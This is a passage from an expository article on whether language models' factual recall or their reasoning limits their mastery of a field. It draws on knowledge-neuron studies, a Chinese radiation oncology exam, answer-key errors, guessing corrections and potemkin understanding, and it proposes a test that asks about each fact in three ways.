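Application questions can also require a model to combine facts, which depends on how it retrieves them. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) described retrieval in three steps. An example prompt is "The Holden Caprice is made by", which is about an Australian car.

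1. In the early layers, the model adds information about the car to its hidden state at the last token of "Holden Caprice".
2. Information about the relation, "is made by", reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention at that last token reads out the part of the car's information that fits the relation, "General Motors".

This fits the experiment by Jang and colleagues, in which replacing only the last token's hidden state let a model retrieve a capital it had already stored.

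To answer "Who chairs the company that makes the Holden Caprice?", a model has to retrieve the car's maker, General Motors, and then that company's chair, Mary Barra. If it answers immediately, it has to do both in one pass through its layers, completing the first retrieval early enough for the remaining layers to use the result. If it writes "General Motors" first, it can start the second retrieval from that text.

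*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two-step questions like this one. The researchers kept only questions for which a model could state both facts separately. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models still got only 47% to 69% of the two-step questions right.

The researchers then looked for each fact's "knowledge neurons", the feed-forward units that contribute most to the correct answer when the model is asked for that fact alone. These units were about 8% to 13% less active on the two-step questions than on single-fact questions. When the prompt included worked examples with written steps, they became more active than on single-fact questions.

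To test whether this mattered, the researchers amplified the units on questions the models had got wrong and switched them off on questions the models had got right. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen units.

| Change to the model | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers corrected by amplifying** | | | |
| Units for the first fact | 18.2% | 19.6% | 21.2% |
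| Units for the second fact | 28.6% | 30.4% | 34.5% |
| Units for both facts | 31.1% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Random units | 2.7% | 17.8% | 0.9% |
| **Right answers lost by switching off** | | | |
| Units for both facts | 77.3% | 63.9% | 91.6% |
| Random units | 9.0% | 25.5% | 3.7% |

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* attributes more than a third of the reasoning errors to failed retrieval. That share is probably too high. In Llama 2, random units produced half of the effect. The researchers also chose the second fact's units for pushing the model towards "Mary Barra", the final answer, so amplifying them may give the model the answer without the model retrieving General Motors.

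The first fact's units are a better test, since the researchers chose them for producing "General Motors". Amplifying them corrected about a fifth of the errors. For Mistral and Llama 3, that was far more than amplifying random units corrected, but for Llama 2 the difference was only 2 points. So failing to retrieve the first fact probably causes some of the errors in at least two of the models. Current models usually write out intermediate steps, which should make this kind of failure less common.

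### Recalled facts and supplied facts in one question

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, built questions that require both a remembered fact and one given in the prompt. They wrote biographies of invented people, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to memorise some of the facts, and supplied others only in the prompt. One question asks for the occupation of the business partner of the chief editor of Global View. The prompt gives the editor's name, and the model has to remember the rest.

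One copy of the model was trained to recall facts and to use facts it was given, but never to do both at once. On combined questions, which require both, it scored 35% when the questions followed familiar patterns, while a second copy trained directly on combined questions scored 90%. But when a question involved a relation that had appeared in no training question, the second copy scored only 18%, below the first copy's 24%.

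Reinforcement learning on combined questions then nearly doubled the first copy's scores. Copies that had learned only one of the two skills gained much less. Cheng and colleagues also ran the test that Yue and colleagues had used. Without reinforcement learning, the first copy didn't catch up with its trained version even with 512 attempts, but the copy that had started with combined questions caught up with its trained version after about 32.

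Cheng and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, and found the first mistake in each answer. Before the training, 86% of these first mistakes involved a supplied fact, and they came on average 18.5% of the way through the chain of reasoning. Afterwards, 70% involved a remembered fact, and they came 72% of the way through. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show that recall got worse. The model had become better at using the supplied facts and reaching the later steps, where it then failed to remember something.

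The same thing may have happened to larger models. As training improves their reasoning, more of their remaining errors should come from missing facts. This would fit the ListQA results, where giving Claude Opus 4.6 the Wikipedia page removed most of its errors.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the two skills separately. A model trained to answer from memory scored 94% on familiar patterns but only 4% on relations that weren't in any of its training questions. A model trained to answer from the prompt scored 99% on familiar patterns and 70% on new relations. The two tests used different questions, but that probably doesn't explain such a large contrast. Learning to use supplied facts carried over to new relations much better than learning to retrieve stored ones.

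In a more realistic example from medicine, Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on 24,000 questions built from chains of medical facts. In one chain, diabetes predisposes a patient to kidney disease, which can cause anaemia. The model beat other reasoning models in all 15 areas of medicine that they tested, and its lead was widest on the hardest questions, as we would expect if hard cases require more facts. But the training taught both facts and ways of connecting them, and the test questions came from the same medical database, so we can't tell from this result which of the two helped more.

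### Separating the weights

If recall and reasoning used different weights, researchers could damage one and leave the other intact. Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They split a model's weights into components according to how sharply the training loss changes when each component changes. This separated components that many inputs share from those that mainly serve memorised text. After they removed the second group, the model recited much less of its training text and got worse at closed-book factual questions, but it could still answer questions from a supplied passage and do general logical reasoning.

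Arithmetic got worse along with factual recall. One explanation is that a model may store some results, such as 7 × 3 = 21, much as it stores a date. Another is that arithmetic has to be exact, so it may depend on specialised weights even when the model hasn't memorised the answer. Ruis and colleagues' findings favour the second explanation, since documents containing the results of individual steps had little influence on the answers. Neither study settles the question, which matters for the recall gap because mathematics tests are a common measure of reasoning.

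Kaplan and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest a similar division, in which attention layers learn how to answer and feed-forward layers learn the facts. The weights used to reason from supplied information therefore seem fairly separate from those used for recall, although this division doesn't match the usual one between mathematics and trivia.

Reasoning and recall are much harder to separate when a question doesn't supply the facts. If a clinical case requires five facts and a model recalls each one 90% of the time, independently, it will have all five only 59% of the time. Better reasoning can't raise its score much above that unless the model can infer a missing fact or rule out the wrong answers without it. Recall depends less on reasoning. A model can often state the half-life of iodine-131 without any reasoning, and reasoning helps mainly when the model can't retrieve a fact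 directly.

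## What a recall gap says about mastery of a domain

Most questions labelled as reasoning also require recall, so it is hard to judge how well a model knows a field from separate scores for the two. A reader who sees a model do worse on recall than on reasoning may still conclude that it understands the field and only lacks some details, or that it can't have mastered a field whose basic facts it gets wrong. The radiation oncology exam that Zhou and colleagues gave to several models is a good test of both conclusions.

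### One exam, three different gaps

Chinese doctors take this exam for promotion from resident to attending physician. The last column of the table gives a 95% interval for the gap, calculated from the number of questions of each type.

| Model | Recall (346 questions) | Reasoning (216 questions) | Reasoning minus recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 81.0% | 9.6 points | 3 to 17 |
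| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.4% | 79.6% | −4.8 points | −11 to 2 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 85.3% | 88.0% | 2.7 points | −3 to 8 |

Only GPT-5's gap is clearly different from zero. The gap alone is a poor guide to mastery, because a model that scored 50% on both kinds of question would have no gap but a much lower overall score than GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 75.1% overall, well above the pass mark of 60%. The one specialist who took the exam scored 81.3%, but one person is too few to set a standard.

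All the models answered the same questions. If the recall questions were harder, Gemini should have done worse on them too, but it did slightly better. So GPT-5's gap is probably related to what it knows.

Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5's 140 wrong answers. They set aside 64 because GPT-5 gave no explanation or an ambiguous one, and two senior oncologists sorted the other 76.

| Cause of error | Errors | Share |
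|---|---|---|
| Followed guidelines that differ from Chinese ones | 33 | 43.4% |
| Used Western statistics | 16 | 21.1% |
| Invented facts or reasoned badly | 27 | 35.5% |

For example, one question was what share of all cancers are head and neck tumours. GPT-5 answered less than 5%, citing American figures, but the answer key has 5–10% because some of these cancers are more common in China.

The first two causes account for 49 errors, or 64.5% of those classified. Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 mainly lacked local knowledge rather than reasoning ability. This is plausible, but those 49 errors are only 35% of all 140. If every unclassified error had one of the same two causes, the share would be 81%.

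Zhou and colleagues also don't report how many of the 49 errors were on recall questions, which greatly affects the gap. GPT-5 missed 99 recall questions and 41 reasoning questions. If the 49 errors split in the same proportion, accepting those answers would raise its scores to about 81% on recall and 88% on reasoning, and the gap would shrink to about 6 points. If all 49 were on recall questions, its recall score would rise to 86%, above its reasoning score.

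Accepting these answers makes sense for judging whether GPT-5 has learned radiation oncology in general. But the prompt told each model to answer as a doctor preparing for the Chinese exam and to follow Chinese guidelines. A doctor in Beijing needs the Chinese dose, and a model that gives another one despite this instruction either can't recall the Chinese dose or can't distinguish it from the other. Language is unlikely to be the reason, since GPT-5 scored only one point higher when the researchers translated the exam into English.

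Some mismatches are harder to excuse than others. One question asks for the dose of radiotherapy after surgery for stage I seminoma, an early testicular cancer. The answer key gives 20–30 gray (a unit of absorbed radiation), but GPT-5 recommended 40–45. Zhou and colleagues trace its answer to international protocols for salvage or high-risk treatment. If they are right, GPT-5 picked a protocol meant for a different kind of patient, which is close to a reasoning error. The exam scores this the same as a wrong statistic about head and neck tumours, though the wrong dose is much more likely to harm someone.

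Answer keys cause trouble in other medical tests too. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 3,076 questions from four English-language benchmarks. All twelve missed 107 of them, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then audited the keys. It judged the keyed answer to be wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option for 65 of the 107 questions, but found no fault with the keys for 60 questions that every model got right. No doctor checked these verdicts, and models can share a mistake. Still, when many models give the same answer and it is marked wrong, a tester should check the key before deciding that the models lack a fact.

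### Chance, guessing and the choice of questions

Even with a perfect answer key, chance would leave the size of GPT-5's gap uncertain. The standard error of the difference between two scores is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions in each set. For GPT-5 it is 3.6 points. A 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction, which gives the range of 3 to 17 points. Halving that range would take four times as many questions. The true range is probably somewhat wider, because 102 of the questions share a patient case with others, so misreading one case can produce several wrong answers.

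Guessing makes a gap look smaller. If a model knows a share k of the answers and picks blindly among five options for the rest, its score is

s = k + (1 − k)/5, so k = (s − 0.2)/0.8

This correction lowers GPT-5's scores to 64% and 76% and widens the gap from 9.6 points to 12. The margin of error grows in proportion, so the evidence for a gap gets no stronger. The correction is approximate, because Zhou and colleagues specify five options only for the 388 standard questions.

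Models may do better than guess blindly by ruling out some options, and this can matter more than the correction for guessing. Suppose the details of a case let GPT-5 rule out three of the five options on every reasoning question it can't answer, while on recall questions it has to guess among all five. The corrected scores would then be 64% for recall and 62% for reasoning, so the gap would be gone.

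Answer options contain clues to the correct answer. *PersianMedQA* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 35.6% on four-option medical questions when given only the options, compared with 25% for random guessing. On medical ethics it scored 46.8%, partly because phrases such as "informed consent" tend to appear in correct options.

Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from 2,576 of their multiple-choice questions, and the average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of this drop comes from questions that make little sense without the options, such as those asking which statement is true. But the drop ranged from about 24 to 40 points across models, so multiple-choice scores can also be misleading about which model recalls more.

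Test builders can lower scores by choosing questions that models get wrong. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried each question proposed for *Humanity's Last Exam* on leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly. SimpleQA also favours questions that earlier models missed. This keeps a test difficult for longer, but a low score on it doesn't measure what share of a field a model knows.

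The effect can be large. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 600 questions correctly and a 20% chance on each of another 400. Its average score on all 1,000 is 62%. A tester asks every question once and keeps only those the model misses, about 380 of them. When the same model answers these 380 again, it will score about 31%. If the tester compares this with the model's 62% score on an unfiltered set of reasoning questions, the 31-point gap comes entirely from selection.

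Even without such a filter, recall and reasoning questions usually test different facts. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 sort 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks by the knowledge they require and how hard that knowledge is to apply. Among questions that made it obvious how a fact applied, 40% required specialised professional knowledge, compared with 77% of those where the model had to choose between competing rules. A lower score on the second group could therefore come from missing knowledge, faulty reasoning or both.

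Recall alone was enough to answer 61% of the Korean questions. Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance in *From Remembering to Metacognition*, where most of the popular benchmarks concentrated on remembering and understanding. A high average on tests like these is mainly evidence of recall.

### Getting a case right without the fact

Suppose GPT-5's scores of 71% and 81% had come from questions about the same facts, with one fact needed for each case. It would then have to solve some cases without being able to state the fact they depend on. Let r be the share of facts that it recalls when asked directly. Let u be its success rate on cases where it recalls the fact, and c its success rate on the others. Its application score is

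a = r × u + (1 − r) × c

Even if the model makes perfect use of every fact it recalls (u = 1), those facts account for only 71 of the 81 points. The remaining 10 must come from the 29% of cases where it can't recall the fact, so it must get about 34% of those cases right some other way.

The figure rises if the model sometimes misuses a fact it knows. It also rises if we remove lucky guesses from the recall score, which lowers that score to 64%.

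| Success when the fact is recalled (u) | Success needed without it, recall at 71% | Success needed without it, recall at 64% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34% | 47% |
| 95% | 46% | 56% |
| 90% | 59% | 65% |

A model could reach 34% by ruling out two of five options and guessing among the other three. The higher figures require better clues, as do cases that depend on more than one fact. If each case required two facts, and the model recalled each independently 71% of the time, it would have both in only half the cases and would have to get 61% of the rest right.

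Language models can score well above chance on multiple-choice questions about a subject they have never studied. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) tested models on the Glianorex, an organ that doesn't exist. A doctor invented its basic anatomy and diseases, and two language models used the doctor's notes to write textbooks and 488 four-option questions. The models that took the test had never seen the textbooks, but they averaged 64%. Two doctors who answered 100 of the questions each scored 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

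The models probably had an advantage over the doctors, because other language models wrote the questions and may have left clues in the wording that help a model. Real exams may contain fewer such clues. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat a good score on cases as proof that a model knows the facts behind them.

The details of a case may also help a model recall a fact that it can't state when asked directly, much as listing the earlier kings of Nepal helped Gemini 2.5 Flash name the tenth. This kind of help is more useful than a list of five possible answers that includes the correct one, because it would carry over to a clinic, where patients come with such details but no list of answers.

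A reasoning score above the recall score is therefore weak evidence that a model understands a field deeply but knows only some of its facts, because the difference may also come from the answer options.

### Correct definitions and faulty use

A model can also have the opposite problem and state a rule correctly without being able to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in a predictable way, so a few well-chosen questions can reveal the mistake.

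Mancoridis and colleagues describe this formally. An interpretation f of a concept marks every possible definition or example of it as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

if a human interpretation f agrees with f* on all of S, then f = f*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers them correctly but its interpretation of the concept still differs elsewhere from f*, the correct interpretation. If this can happen, an exam designed to detect human misunderstandings may miss a model's.

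Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. On the concepts they had defined correctly, the models misclassified examples 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (The published rate is 0.55 because the paper doubles it so that 1 means chance.) The models also failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked for a change to an existing one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when using it, and then correctly answered that its words didn't rhyme.

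A tester who asked these models only for definitions would have concluded that they had nearly mastered all three subjects. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern on the oncology exam, where recall was its lower score.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't use, and that Mancoridis and colleagues tested no people for comparison. This is a good objection to their claim that no human would fail in this way. It matters less for the question of mastery, because a person who can define a dominant strategy but can't recognise one hasn't mastered game theory either.

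A longer exam may not solve the problem. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated one by requiring correct answers to several classification questions as well as a correct definition, and models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. All seven models are now old, but one, DeepSeek-R1, was already trained to think at length and was no better overall than the others at producing or changing examples.

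The size of this problem depends heavily on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise a character's mental state with how well they apply that knowledge. On one benchmark, a Llama model scored 99.4% on recognition and 27.5% on application. On another, the gap ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points, and on a third, a Qwen model did 7.3 points better on one kind of applied question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this and similar research and describes models' applied understanding as real but uneven, which seems right.

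In mathematics, *CORE* (2025) reports that when models failed an exercise, they could usually still describe the concept it required. But the researchers told the models which concept to describe, such as linear independence. Solving a problem also requires working out which concept applies, and a model may fail at that step even if it could have used the concept once someone named it.

### Whether search makes recall matter less

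People often respond to a low recall score by pointing out that a model can look facts up. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving models access to Chinese clinical guidelines, which could correct many of GPT-5's errors. The ListQA results support this suggestion, since access to a Wikipedia page removed most of Claude Opus 4.6's mistakes. Careful doctors also check a dose instead of relying on memory, so a model that can't recite one isn't necessarily incompetent.

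How much search helps depends on how hard the facts are to apply. To test this, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.5 list the facts and rules behind each of a set of existing exam questions, then write new questions that relied on the same list. In the easier new questions, one rule was relevant and the tested model had to judge whether the case met its conditions. In the harder ones, two or more rules competed and the model had to decide which one governed the case. After automatic checks and human review, 287 questions remained.

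Eight models answered each question closed-book, then with three relevant facts supplied. With the facts, all but one model scored between 83% and 100% on the easier questions. On the harder ones, the range was 63% to 94%. Adding statements about how the facts relate, such as which rule is an exception to another, raised every model's score on the harder questions by 3 to 15 points.

So supplying facts corrects most errors when only one rule applies, but leaves more errors uncorrected when rules compete. The last step also blurs the line between knowledge and application, because a doctor or lawyer has to know that one rule is an exception to another, and a search for the main rule may not reveal this.

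The strongest models have less trouble with the harder versions. The researchers had both easier and harder new versions of 30 of the original questions. A Korean model, A.X K1, fell from 52% on the easier versions to 22% on the harder ones, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 93% to 82%, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93% on both. The samples are small, and the scores are low partly by design, because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, had answered wrongly.

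Search is also limited because a model has to identify when it is needed. GPT-5's figure for head and neck tumours came from a respected American source, so the model would have had little reason to check it. A search might have returned the same figure. To choose the right source, GPT-5 would have needed to recall that the Chinese and American figures differ.

Search therefore makes remembering isolated values much less important, but it does little to replace the knowledge a model needs to decide what to look up and which source to trust.

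### Asking about each fact in three ways

A better test of mastery would use the same facts throughout and ask about each of them in three ways, as with the half-life of iodine-131. For the seminoma dose, the questions could be:

1. What is the highest dose that Chinese guidelines recommend after surgery for stage I seminoma? (30 gray)
2. The highest recommended dose is 30 gray. A plan delivers 15 sessions of 2.5 gray each. By how much does it exceed the limit? (7.5 gray)
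3. A plan for a Chinese patient with stage I seminoma delivers 15 sessions of 2.5 gray each after surgery. By how much does it exceed the highest recommended dose? (7.5 gray)

None of these questions has options to eliminate. The closest existing test, by Kim and colleagues, is multiple-choice and doesn't test for the facts directly.

The combination of results for each fact would suggest where a model goes wrong.

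| Asked directly | Fact supplied | Fact needed but not supplied | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The model lacks the fact or can't reach it |
| Right | Right | Wrong | It doesn't bring the fact to mind when a case requires it |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | It can't use the fact |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The case reminds it of the fact or allows another route |

The averages would also be informative. If recall and use are independent and the model has no other way to reach the answer, a model that recalls 71% of the facts and correctly uses 95% of those it is given should get about 67% of the cases right. A much higher score would mean that the cases themselves help, while a much lower one would mean that the model loses track of facts in the middle of a problem, as some small models did on two-step questions about cars and company chairs.

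Using the same facts in both versions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a test covers 346 facts, a model scores 71% on the first version and 81% on the third, and it gets 20% of the facts right in only one of the two. The margin of error for the gap would be about 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 6.3 if the two versions had tested different facts.

Evaluators should ask each question several times, because a single run can't distinguish a model that always gets the same 71% of facts right from one that has a 71% chance of getting any given fact right each time. Both score about 71% on one run, but the second has only a 3% chance of answering a given question correctly ten times in a row. A hospital could work around the first model's gaps if it knew where they were, but it could never be sure of the second model's answers.

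The choice of facts matters as much as the wording of the questions. Testers should draw the facts from the field's syllabus without first checking which ones models miss. The answer key should specify the country and the edition of the guidelines, and specialists should check it for other defensible answers. Several specialists should also take the test so that the models' scores can be compared with theirs.

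A fixed list of facts may miss the point at which a model's knowledge runs out. *DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) looks for that point by asking follow-up questions about whatever the model has just mentioned. If a model answers a question about influenza by mentioning a class of drugs, the next question is about those drugs. Questions at levels 1 to 3 cover common knowledge, 4 to 6 textbook knowledge and 7 to 9 professional knowledge. In tests of five leading models on medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing, the expected depth of valid answers ranged from 3.45 to 7.55, and no model was best in all four fields.

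Because this method bases its questions on the model's answers, a model that mentions only simple ideas may get easier follow-ups than one that goes into detail. The method also tests only recall. If testers asked all three versions of a question at each level, they could see whether a model stops being able to use facts at the same depth where it stops being able to state them.
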